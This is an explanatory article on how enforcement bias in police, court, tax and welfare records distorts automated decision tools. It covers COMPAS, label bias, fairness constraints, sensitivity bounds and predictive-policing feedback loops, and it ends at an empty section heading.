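# Enforcement bias and algorithmic bias in automated decision tools

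## What enforcement bias and algorithmic bias mean

Enforcement bias is uneven patrolling, arrest, audit or investigation of people who behave similarly. It skews official records in the same way, because police forces, tax offices and welfare agencies record only the wrongdoing they find, and they look harder in some places than in others. Algorithmic bias, in the narrow sense, is a systematic difference between groups that a statistical model's design or fitting adds to any already in its data. Many authors use the term more broadly, for any skewed output.

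Both biases can affect automated decision tools. Police departments use software to forecast crime, courts use it to score defendants, and tax and welfare agencies use it to choose whom to check. Developers usually build these tools from the agencies' records. When the results burden one group more than others, the cause may be the enforcement, the model or both.

### From an act to a database entry

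An arrest for buying cannabis on a street corner becomes a police record through several steps. First, somebody bought the drug. Then somebody had to notice. With a burglary, that is usually the victim, who may or may not call the police. Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026) point out in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* that willingness to report varies with the type of crime, the community and its trust in the police. Such differences between groups or places are called reporting bias. A cannabis sale has no victim to call the police, so detection depends a good deal on where commanders sent patrols that day. The officer who saw the sale then chose to make an arrest rather than give a warning or do nothing. Finally, somebody entered the arrest in a database with an offence code, a time and a place.

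Enforcement bias can enter when police plan patrols, when they decide whether to arrest someone and, less obviously, when they record the data. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, relay a researcher's account of Louisiana agencies that targeted Latino people and then recorded them as white on the tickets. Algorithmic bias can enter only later, when someone fits a model to the finished database.

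What comes out at the end is an enforcement record, meaning a record that exists because an authority acted. The share of actual offences that end up in it is the detection rate. Suppose that residents of two neighbourhoods each make 1,000 illegal purchases in a year, and that police detect 2% of them in the first neighbourhood and 1% in the second. The database then holds 20 arrests for one and 10 for the other, and anybody who reads arrests as crimes will conclude that the first neighbourhood has twice the drug trade. Undoing the distortion takes a single division, which *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) gives as:

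crimes = arrests / arrest rate

The detection rate here is the arrest rate, and dividing the arrests by it gives 1,000 in both cases (20 / 0.02 and 10 / 0.01). Nobody can work out this rate from the arrests alone, and the estimates in that paper rest on two national surveys, one of drug use and one of crime victims. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives a stylised example with the same structure. In it, arrests depend on a person's behaviour and on the level of policing in the neighbourhood, and the analyst can observe the arrests and the neighbourhood but not the behaviour.

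### What the tools learn from

Place-based predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will be recorded, so that commanders can send patrols there. Ziosi and Pruss describe its input as data on past crime incidents, including what happened, where and when. Many of these records begin with a call from the public, so the data contain reporting bias as well as enforcement bias. Drug offences are seldom called in, so records of them come much closer to reflecting enforcement alone.

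A risk assessment instrument scores a person, rather than a place, by estimating their chance of being re-arrested or missing a court date. Judges and parole boards consult the score when deciding bail, sentencing or parole. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product used in US courts. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019), COMPAS uses 137 features. These include the person's prior arrests and the arrests of friends and family.

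A model's label is the outcome that developers train it to predict. For a risk assessment instrument, the label is typically re-arrest within some period, such as two years. The enforcement record therefore supplies both the inputs and the label, and people whom the police watch closely will tend to have longer records when they are assessed and to add to them faster afterward. Some tools fall between the two kinds. For example, from 2012 to 2019 the Chicago police used a list of likely perpetrators and victims of violence, which was person-based but served policing rather than the courts.

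The same problem can arise outside policing, such as when a tax office trains a model on past audit findings or a welfare agency trains one on past fraud investigations. Suresh and Guttag (2019) give a factory example in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. If managers monitor one group of workers more strictly, they will observe more errors in that group, and the apparently higher error rate can then become the reason for monitoring it further. The cycle is called a feedback loop when a model's predictions direct the monitoring and the resulting records train the next model.

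### Conduct and label as yardsticks

To find enforcement bias, researchers have to compare enforcement with conduct, which requires a benchmark that does not depend on the record they are testing. Good benchmarks are scarce. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* notes that the available data on policing "are selected by the police", and uses differences in how intensively officers enforce to estimate who was at risk of arrest in Chicago and Seattle. Black civilians made up 56 percent of the people arrested but about 49 percent of the potential arrestees. The estimate is less independent than a survey would be because it still comes from police data.

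Even with a good survey, it can be hard to decide what counts as "comparable conduct." *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* reports that non-Hispanic Black people made up 13% of past-year cannabis users in the United States and 23% of the drug arrests that users reported. Their share of arrests is nearly double their share of users, but it is close to their share of reported purchases, which is 24%. If the risk of arrest comes with each purchase, the excess disappears. It is not obvious which comparison is right. The article also cites research suggesting that African Americans make riskier purchases, for example outdoors, and buying outdoors is risky partly because police patrol the streets. Comparing arrests with purchases may therefore explain away some of what a critic would call enforcement bias.

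The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) treats the motive for biased behaviour as a separate question, which comes after whether police deploy proactive tactics in a racially disparate way and whether biased behaviour accounts for the disparity. Enforcement bias as defined above can exist without any hostility, for instance when a commander draws up a patrol plan in good faith from last year's arrests. It can also involve too little enforcement as well as too much, so a neighbourhood where the police ignore burglaries suffers from it as much as one where they stop everybody.

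Tests for algorithmic bias compare a model's predictions with its label, the recorded outcome. One common test is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the recorded outcome at the same rate in every group. If 30% of white defendants with a score of six are re-arrested, about 30% of Black defendants with that score should be too. Other tests compare error rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with no re-arrest whom the tool rated high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a re-arrest whom it rated low-risk. A large difference between groups in either rate is a common sign of unfairness, though its cause may lie in the data as well as in the model.

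Such tests can miss differences in enforcement. Suppose that courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and that 400 in each group commit a new offence within two years. Police catch half of these offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second, which makes 200 re-arrests and 100. A model whose scores average 20% for the first group and 10% for the second can be perfectly calibrated to re-arrests, although 40% of each group reoffended. Error rates based on re-arrests have the same problem. If the tool rated any of the 300 uncaught offenders in the second group high-risk, the test would count those ratings as errors.

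Label bias is a gap between a label and the conduct it stands for that differs between groups. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses the term for models that predict arrest as a proxy for criminal behaviour. Suresh and Guttag attribute the higher false positive rates of Black defendants under COMPAS partly to mismeasured inputs such as prior arrests. They add that the label complicates the evaluation because it records only re-arrest.

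Clear cases of algorithmic bias in the narrow sense are easier to find outside policing. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) discusses the model that assigned British school-leavers their A-level grades in 2020, after the pandemic forced exams to be cancelled. Stinson attributes the problem to how tightly the model tied each pupil to their school's past results, rather than to the presence of those results in the training data. If a school had never produced an A\*, the top grade, the model could not predict one for any of its pupils, however good they were.

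Stinson reports a more abstract case involving k-means, a standard method for sorting data points into a chosen number of clusters. The method places cluster centres to keep the total distance from points to centres small. If the data contain one large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, k-means with two centres will put both inside the large group and treat the small group as outliers. A modified objective, run on the same data, gives each group its own centre, so the difference can only come from the method.

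### A phrase with several meanings

In writing on crime prediction, the phrase "enforcement bias" dates back to at least February 2021, when a group at the University of Chicago used it in the title and keywords of a preprint, *Precise Event-level Prediction of Urban Crime Reveals Signature of Enforcement Bias* (Rotaru, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The group built a model that forecasts crime, and they modelled arrests separately to look for bias in how the police respond. They reported that the response depended on a neighbourhood's wealth and disadvantaged poorer areas when crime rose. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a later version in June 2022.

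Ziosi and Pruss, who interviewed people in and around Chicago about that model, defined the phrase as "uneven or disproportionate patrolling, arrests, or other actions by police toward certain neighborhoods". The definition given at the start is wider than theirs. It also covers audits and investigations, and it applies to groups of people as well as places. Ziosi and Pruss also call the Chicago finding evidence of "algorithmic bias", which they define broadly as "the disparate treatment of or impact on protected groups by an algorithm". The finding is not evidence of algorithmic bias in the narrow sense, because the alleged bias belongs to the police and the researchers used the model to look for it.

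Jiang and colleagues use "enforcement bias" in nearly the opposite way, to mean "group disparities in predicted policing exposure induced by model errors". They count potential over-policing when the model forecasts a crime that the records don't show, and potential under-policing when it misses a crime that the records do show. A model that perfectly reproduced skewed records would make no errors, so it would show no enforcement bias on this measure. Their usage is therefore closer to algorithmic bias, but not identical to it, because they say the errors may come from the model, the data or both.

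Parts of enforcement bias have older names, such as "selective enforcement", which lawyers use. The legal scholar Nirej Sekhon observes that courts see police discretion as the latitude of individual officers, and regulate it by asking how much an officer knew about a suspect's likely guilt. An arrest can pass that test even if arrests overall are distributed very unevenly. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* uses the term "differential enforcement", which is nearly a synonym for enforcement bias.

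Computer scientists more often use the term measurement bias. In Suresh and Guttag's scheme, this covers any distortion from choosing or measuring a model's inputs and labels, so it is broader than label bias. For example, it includes the distortion in medical data when doctors miss a diagnosis more often in women. Enforcement bias is best understood as one cause of these distortions, and reporting bias is another. Researchers cannot tell from a skewed label alone which of them produced it.

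Mehrabi and colleagues list measurement bias and algorithmic bias separately, and reserve the latter for bias that is absent from the input data and "added purely by the algorithm". Not everyone agrees that much bias is of this second kind. Stinson recounts a public quarrel in June 2020, after an image-sharpening tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson answers that bias can arise not only in the data but also in design and fitting.

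For enforcement records, LeCun's diagnosis may well be right, but his remedy may still fail. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. The other has a hiring model trained on human ratings that mark women down. He collects ratings of more women, but the model doesn't improve because the new ratings come from the same kind of raters. Arrest data resemble the ratings, because next year's arrests will come from much the same patrols as last year's. Stinson notes that a database may include everyone ever convicted and still not be a random sample of the people who commit crimes. There is no obvious way to collect data on the people who were never caught.

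This is also why many critics, as Ziosi and Pruss report, think calibration is the wrong test of a tool when the underlying data reflect structural injustice. These critics claim that changing the algorithm alone cannot correct enforcement bias, a claim that can be tested against evidence from policing, courts, taxation and welfare.

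## What theory shows about correcting a model trained on biased records

Elementary probability can test much of the critics' claim before any field data come into it. Assume for now that police never arrest an innocent person. People then enter the record only by offending and getting caught, so:

P(recorded | x, g) = d(x, g) × P(offence | x, g)

Here x is everything the model uses about a person, such as age and prior arrests, g is the person's group, and d(x, g) is the detection rate for offenders with those features in that group. The formula is the earlier rule that crimes equal arrests divided by the arrest rate, rearranged and applied separately to each kind of person. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use the same relation to study risk assessment instruments, and call people who reoffend but escape re-arrest "hidden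 recidivists". They assume there are no false arrests to keep the algebra short, but concede that this is implausible. Allowing for false arrests would add another unknown rate to the formula and make the problem harder.

Arrest records provide an estimate of the left-hand side. They contain no separate information about the two factors on the right.

### Two worlds with the same records

Two hypothetical groups each contain 1,000 people. In World A, both groups offend at the same rate, but police catch half of the offenders in group 1 and a quarter of those in group 2. In World B, police catch half of the offenders in both groups, but people in group 2 offend half as often as people in group 1.

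| | World A, group 1 | World A, group 2 | World B, group 1 | World B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded offenders | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

World A has enforcement bias and World B has none, but both produce the same police records, so a developer who has only the records cannot tell which world they come from. Collecting more records doesn't help, because even a million people per group would only pin down the recorded rates of 10% and 5% more precisely. A better method doesn't help either, because any method would give the same answer in both worlds. The developer could add inputs such as age or address, but the detection rate may differ for every combination of inputs. Statisticians call the offending rate in group 2 non-identifiable, because the records are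 consistent with any rate from 5%, if police catch every offender, to 100%, if they catch one in twenty.

Now suppose the developer trains a model whose only input is the person's group. It will score everyone in group 1 at 10% and everyone in group 2 at 5%. The model is calibrated to arrest in both worlds, because its scores match the recorded rates. In World B, its scores are half the true risk for both groups, so it correctly rates group 1 as twice as risky as group 2. In World A, the model gives the same ratio, but that ratio is wrong.

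The developer could add a fairness constraint, a rule that makes some statistic equal across groups. If that statistic is the average score, everyone might get a score of 7.5%. In World A, this correctly gives the two groups the same score, although their true rate is 20%. In World B, it hides a real difference between the groups.

A developer who knew the detection rates could recover each group's true risk by dividing its recorded rate by its detection rate. In World A, 10% / 0.5 and 5% / 0.25 both give 20%. In World B, dividing by that world's detection rates gives 20% and 10%. The correction works only if the detection rates are accurate. Using World A's rates in World B would give group 2 a risk of 20%, twice the true figure.

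The critics are right that, without outside information about detection, nobody can know whether a change to the algorithm has corrected enforcement bias or added a new error. The bolder claim that no such change can ever work is false, as the division shows. Surveys of offending or random audits may supply detection rates directly. If there is evidence that police record another label more evenly, a developer can switch to it. Otherwise, an analyst can try a range of assumptions about detection and see how much the conclusions change.

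### Fairness constraints when the labels are wrong

Forcing average scores to be equal assumes that World A is the true one, and other constraints rest on their own assumptions. Calibration and equal false positive rates assume that the labels are accurate. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) point out, with fields such as healthcare in mind, that this can hide serious unfairness. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on such metrics often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

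Liao and Naghizadeh (2023), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, found that naively applying a fairness constraint to biased data can worsen unfairness and also make the decision-maker lose money or accuracy. They supported their analysis with experiments on three real datasets, including credit scores. Favier et al. (2023), in *How to Be Fair?*, found in a compatible theoretical analysis that the correction that works depends on the type of bias in the data, and that minimising a measure of unfairness does not always produce the fairest distribution.

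However, biased records distort some statistics less than others. Suppose a tool rated 60 of the 100 recorded offenders in group 1 high-risk, and 30 of the 50 in group 2. It missed 40% of recorded offenders in each group, so its false negative rates are equal. If the police catch a random sample of offenders within each group, the uncaught offenders resemble the caught ones, and the tool will have missed about 40% of them too. The false negative rates for actual offending are then equal in both World A and World B, and we can conclude this without knowing the detection rates.

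But "a random draw" is a doubtful assumption about detection. Police may be more likely to catch people they already know, who have long records and high scores. Uncaught offenders would then have lower scores, and the tool would miss more of them than the records suggest. Fogliato and colleagues think a tool is unlikely to flag uncaught recidivists at a higher rate than caught ones.

### Distortion or difference

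The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), gives the best-known argument that adjusting the algorithm doesn't address the underlying problem. She starts from the distinction between World A and World B, although she doesn't use those terms. A racial disparity in arrests may be a distortion, produced when police or the public treat similar conduct differently, or it may reflect a real difference in offending. She complains that people in the debate often assume one or the other without saying so.

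Mayson sees clear distortion in marijuana arrests but takes no position on violent crime. In the data from Broward County, Florida, that journalists used to test COMPAS, Black people had higher arrest rates for violence. She notes that the researchers Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp read such disparities as differences in offending. She adds that any real difference would result from segregation and deprivation, not from an innate tendency to commit crime.

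Mayson then argues against three common remedies. One is to leave out race and any input that correlates with it. She gives an example from her time as a public defender in New Orleans, where police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things". Three past arrests were therefore weak evidence of a Black man's risk, but they suggested that a white man was unusually risky. A model that ignores race would treat the two men alike and overestimate the Black man's relative risk.

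Other critics want developers to equalise the outputs, an approach Mayson calls "algorithmic affirmative action". She grants that if the disparity is a distortion of known size, developers should be able to cancel it out. But she thinks the size is rarely known, and that adjusting the data without knowing it makes the predictions match neither the records nor any demonstrable reality.

If offending really differs between groups, Mayson objects to equalising outputs on both practical and conceptual grounds. The practical objection is that equalising makes the model less accurate, and the extra errors may fall on the people the adjustment was meant to help. She cites a study by the criminologist Richard Berk, who adjusted juvenile justice data so that the model would predict violent re-arrest equally often for Black and white juveniles. The adjusted model missed 98% of violent re-arrests of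 Black juveniles and 92% of those of white juveniles. Violent re-arrest was more common among the Black juveniles, and most violent crime is between people of the same race. Mayson infers that, to the extent that arrests correspond to crimes, Black victims would bear more of the harm from the missed cases.

Her conceptual objection is that people with the same risk should get the same rating. To equalise error rates, a developer might have to rate white defendants high-risk at a 15% chance of re-arrest but Black defendants only at 25%. Someone with a 20% chance would then be rated high-risk if white but not if Black.

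This objection is persuasive only if the score measures the right thing. In World A, a score of 10% in group 1 and 5% in group 2 both stand for a 20% risk of offending. A single cut-off of 8% would flag everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2, even though they are equally likely to offend. Treating equal risks equally would require different cut-offs for the two groups. So the principle Mayson uses against equalising outputs in World B supports a form of equalising them in World A, if someone can show that World A is the real one.

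The last remedy is to reject algorithms altogether. Mayson expects this to make matters worse, because judges who assess risk themselves consult the same criminal histories and add their own biases. She also considers a judge's reasoning harder to inspect than an algorithm. She admits that the evidence that algorithms are more accurate is "not watertight", and that much depends on the tool and how courts use it.

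Mayson concludes from this that the underlying problem is prediction itself, because an unequal past leads to unequal predictions, whether a person or an algorithm makes them. This is true of World B, where even perfect records would show a difference. It applies less well to World A, where the two groups behaved alike and only the records differ, so a good enough measure of offending would remove the disparity without anyone having to give up prediction. Mayson allows for this. When the data are distorted, her first choice is to predict something closer to the harm that courts want to prevent, and to stop making predictions if no adequate data exist.

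Mayson gives Pennsylvania's sentencing commission as an example of the restraint she wants. The commission concluded that it couldn't predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores. Where the data are sound, she would keep risk assessment but have a high score usually lead to support rather than detention, so a false positive would do much less damage. The detection-rate formula is not evidence for or against this policy proposal.

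### Errors in the label and errors in the inputs

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) agree with much of Mayson's case against fairness constraints. They also distinguish errors in the label (label bias) from errors in the inputs (feature bias), a distinction that her New Orleans example needs. They regard label bias as "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", and feature bias as much easier to deal with.

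Their example of feature bias involves two people, one Black and one white, who have sold drugs equally often and are equally likely to offend again. The Black defendant probably has more drug arrests, so a model that counts arrests without regard to race will rate him as riskier. The remedy is to include race in the model or fit a separate model for each group. The model can then learn from later outcomes that a drug arrest is weaker evidence of future offending for a Black defendant, and give it less weight.

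This works only if the later outcomes are accurate. Suppose a developer in Mayson's New Orleans includes race but trains the model to predict any new arrest. The police still arrest Black men for trivial things, so the model will learn that a Black man with three arrests is quite likely to have a fourth. Including race could then raise his score when it should lower it. Mayson's remedy for biased inputs therefore depends on first finding a better label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, under label bias, adding an informative input can sometimes make predictions of the true outcome worse.

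Corbett-Davies and Goel see "no perfect solutions" to label bias, and they consider feedback loops in predictive policing an especially harmful form of it. For risk assessment, their best suggestion is to predict arrests for violent crime, which seem less affected by uneven enforcement than drug arrests. They cite Skeem and Lowenkamp, who observe that the racial mix of people arrested for violence is consistent with victims' reports and self-reported offending. They also cite D'Alessio and Stolzenberg, who found white offenders somewhat more likely than Black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault. If that is right, arrest records for some violent crimes may even overstate white people's share of offending.

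Mayson also prefers violent crime as a target, but is less confident about that choice. US police forces that reported figures for 2017 cleared only 45.6% of violent offences by arrest, and 17.6% of property offences. A low detection rate does not distort comparisons between groups if it is equally low in each, but with so few offences leading to arrest, the rate could easily differ between them. Victims' reports are not a perfect check either. If white communities report less of their domestic violence, for instance, both the reports and the arrests will understate violence by white people. Violent crime is also a vague category, since it is debatable whether burglary or a bar fight should count. And the Pennsylvania case suggests that violence can be too rare to predict well. A developer may have to choose between a common outcome that police record unevenly and a rarer one that they record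 more fairly.

The strength of Corbett-Davies and Goel's own argument against equalising error rates also depends on the choice of label. In the Broward County data, police re-arrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that these rates only approximate reoffending, but take them as a sign of real differences. They then suppose that the best policy is to detain anyone with a risk above 25%. Equalising false positive rates would require lowering the cut-off to 17% for white defendants and raising it to 31% for Black defendants. In their view, this would harm white defendants by detaining some unnecessarily, and Black communities by exposing them to more violence after overly lenient releases. The argument is strong if violent arrests track violent offences about equally well in both groups, but it would not carry over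 to a tool that predicts drug arrests.

### When biased policing makes a model more lenient

Corbett-Davies and Goel mention another difficulty with labels: courts cannot observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. Rambachan and Roth start from this problem in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019). They cite Mayson among the writers who warn that biased records lead to biased predictions, and they prove that the opposite can happen.

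An invented example with 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians shows how. In each group, 20 people look nervous, and 10 of them are carrying something illegal. The other 80 look calm, and 4 of them are carrying something illegal. Officers search only the nervous white pedestrians but search every Black pedestrian. The database records race and the result of each search, but not who looked nervous.

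Officers found contraband on 10 of the 20 white people they searched and 14 of the 100 Black people. A model trained only on these searches will therefore put the risk at 50% for white pedestrians and 14% for Black pedestrians, although the true rate is 14% for both. Rambachan and Roth use the term "bias reversal" for this effect, in which indiscriminate searches of Black people produce a model that favours Black people.

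If the developer instead includes everybody and counts those the officers did not search as carrying nothing, the rates become 10 in 100 for white pedestrians and 14 in 100 for Black pedestrians, so the model reproduces the officers' bias. These figures follow the detection-rate formula, since officers detected 10 of the 14 white carriers (71%) and all 14 of the Black ones.

Rambachan and Roth prove both results for officers who apply a lower threshold of suspicion to Black people and who have information that the developer lacks. They also ran a simulation based on New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that had led to a search, so they knew what the officers had found. They then treated some of these people as unsearched to mimic police with different degrees of bias. Half of the sample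 stayed searched each time, and the Black share of those searches varied from 80% to 95%. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained only on the searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, placed more Black people in that half. The simulation builds in the theory's main assumptions, so it illustrates the theorems but is not independent evidence for them.

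The result does more to correct the slogan than to defend tools that learn from arrests. A risk assessment instrument typically counts everyone without a re-arrest as not having reoffended, and a crime forecast treats a street with no recorded drug deals as having none. Like the model that counts unsearched people as innocent, both can be expected to inherit the bias. Reversal is more plausible when an agency trains its model only on cases it has checked, as a tax office might with audited returns. But Rambachan and Roth assume that the checks are accurate, so their theorem does not cover officers who plant evidence on Black people or ignore what they find on white people.

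The mirror comparison is partly right, because a model does reproduce the patterns in its data. But biased enforcement can skew those patterns in either direction, depending on which cases the developer includes and how they label the rest.

### Working out how much bias would change the answer

When nobody knows the detection rates, analysts can still work out how much the rates would have to differ to overturn a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues apply this method, called sensitivity analysis, to tests of fairness.

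Suppose that a tool scored 1,000 white defendants, that 600 of them had no re-arrest, and that it had rated 150 of those 600 high-risk. The false positive rate is 25%. Now suppose that 100 of the 600 did reoffend and got away with it. They no longer count as people who stayed out of trouble, so the denominator falls to 500. If the tool had rated all 100 high-risk, only 50 false positives remain and the true rate is 10%. If it had rated all of them low-risk, the 150 false positives remain and the true rate is 30%. In general:

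(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

Among all defendants in the group, p₀₁ is the share with a high-risk rating and no re-arrest, p₀₀ is the share with a low-risk rating and no re-arrest, and α is the share who are hidden recidivists. The extremes may seem unlikely, but ruling them out requires assumptions beyond the data.

Fogliato and colleagues applied this approach to COMPAS. For simplicity, they treated the arrest record as accurate for Black defendants, so that α stands for the extra hidden offending among white defendants. Setting α at 0.12 makes the two groups reoffend equally often. At that value, the racial gaps in COMPAS's error rates grew for most ways of spreading the hidden recidivists across the scores. One might have expected the gaps to close, because one popular view holds that they are a by-product of different re-arrest rates.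 Given the observed error rates for white defendants, the gaps in false positives and false negatives cannot both be smaller for offending than for arrest at any value of α.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile. In one standard test, it might fail if hidden recidivists made up 4% of white defendants, and it would fail at 7% however they were distributed. In another test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough to overturn it if all of them had a score of eight, and it took 30 when Fogliato and colleagues required them to be more spread out. A small number of hidden cases can therefore change the result of a significance test, but these figures do not show that the resulting error would be large.

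Undetected offending can also make an unbiased tool look biased. The same researchers built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Of the 31,607 white offenders in the data, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 had reoffended without getting caught (6.9% of all white recidivists, caught or not), the score could have been calibrated to actual offending. In that case, a developer who adjusted it to match arrests would have needlessly lowered white offenders' scores and widened the racial gap.

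Because the method makes so few assumptions, its bounds can be too wide to be of much use. One common measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. For white defendants, COMPAS scored about 0.69 on this measure when judged by re-arrests. With α at 0.12, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, and 0.51 is barely better than chance.

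Other methods try to repair the labels themselves. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) notes that how well they work depends on how much error the labels contain, and tests them by varying that amount directly. It also criticises existing sensitivity analysis for relying on a few benchmark datasets that do not represent many kinds of label error. Experimenters know how many errors they added to a dataset, but a police force cannot count the errors in its own labels because it has no clean set to compare them with. Fogliato and colleagues suggest narrowing their bounds with studies of self-reported offending, wrongful arrests and wrongful convictions, which would add information from outside the arrest record.

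## Simulations of policing that learns from its own records

In a simulation, researchers decide where every crime happens, so they can count the crimes missing from the police records, which a real police force cannot do. The program hides some of the crimes, trains a forecasting model on the rest and sends simulated patrols where the model predicts crime. Researchers can then compare the patrols with the full list of crimes to measure the error exactly.

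The drawback of these simulations is that their results depend on the author's choices, mainly the assumed true pattern of crime, the model, and the feedback rule, which sets how many extra records a patrol produces. Researchers have made these choices very differently, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from these differences.

### Oakland's drug records

Most of the simulations use some version of PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program whose developers published their method. It comes from seismology. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and in the same way each recorded crime raises the forecast for its location for a while:

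forecast at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the location's background rate of crime, and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that each crime triggers, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Patrols go next to the locations with the highest forecasts. The formula has no term for race, income or unrecorded crime.

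Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this method on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate actual drug use, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. The estimated rate of drug use varied little across the city, but arrests were far more concentrated. The areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, whose residents are largely non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

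Lum and Isaac used the model to select areas to police for each day of 2011, and it repeatedly selected those already most heavily represented in the records. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This exercise has no feedback rule, so the simulated patrols do not change the records, and the model only reproduces the enforcement bias already in them.

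Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime whenever the model targeted a location, and they included the extra records in the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted places grew wider than it had without the extra records. They thought the 20% increase was plausible because officers under pressure to be productive might look for more arrests. The simulation shows how such extra records would affect the forecasts, but it doesn't test whether patrols generate them.

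PredPol objected that it didn't forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, explained in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that police can enforce drug laws selectively, so the company used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. In The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the Oakland model hypothetical because PredPol used neither drug crimes nor arrests and Oakland did not use PredPol.

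Lum and Isaac replied in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that they had chosen drug offences because health surveys offer an outside benchmark, which is harder to find for property or violent crime. They added that police in Kent, England, had used PredPol for nuisance crimes, where officers also have a lot of discretion. A team led by a PredPol co-founder had won prizes in a federal forecasting contest that covered street crime, which includes drug offences. Lum and Isaac worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit whose *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that their data included crime reports that led to no arrest. The FAQ also argues that any police data are likely to contain enforcement bias, reporting bias or both.

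The reply shows that leaving out drug crime is one company's policy, not a general safeguard. It doesn't show that burglary records are as skewed as drug records, and the Oakland figures can't settle the question. Another problem is that the benchmark places drug crimes where users live. HRDAG answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use happens indoors. But patrols can't see indoors, so differences in how visible drug use is in each area may explain part of the 200-fold gap.

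### A loop that needs no bias at the start

HRDAG also claims that the loop would make even representative data unrepresentative. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues proved this for a simple model with one officer and two regions, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching region. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

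Each region has an assumed true crime rate, and the officer's chance of finding a crime equals the local rate. So the officer is equally good at detecting crime in both regions. The only flaw is that nobody records anything in the region the officer didn't visit.

If the two regions have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random, although it should be even, and the odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the rates differ at all, the region with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of patrols tends to 100%, although it has only 52% of the crime.

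That result describes the limit, which can take extremely long to approach when the rates are so close. Ignoring chance, if the urn starts level, the number of B's balls would have to grow about 100 billion-fold before they outnumbered A's by ten to one. In practice, a more likely problem is that an early accident in the records persists. The runaway can be much faster when the rates are further apart and old records fade, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round. The first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share converged to 100% in a simulation of 1,000 days.

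Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. Suppose that the model gives weight w to crimes that officers discover and 1 − w to crimes that residents report, and that both kinds of record follow the true rates, a and b. Region A's long-run share of patrols, x, then solves:

w(b − a)x² − [w(b − a) + (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0

If w is 0, the first region gets a / (a + b) of the patrols, which is the correct share. If w is 1, one region gets every patrol. For the two Oakland districts, equal weights give the first district 59.9% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct 56.7% than to 100%.

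The weight on discovered crimes, w, is probably low for many offences. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) says that around 80% of crime reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene. Setting w to 0.06 as a rough equivalent gives 56.9%, so the feedback loop almost disappears. The loop would be far stronger for drug offences, which residents seldom report. However, when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even when its data included many reported incidents.

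### A correction that works inside the model

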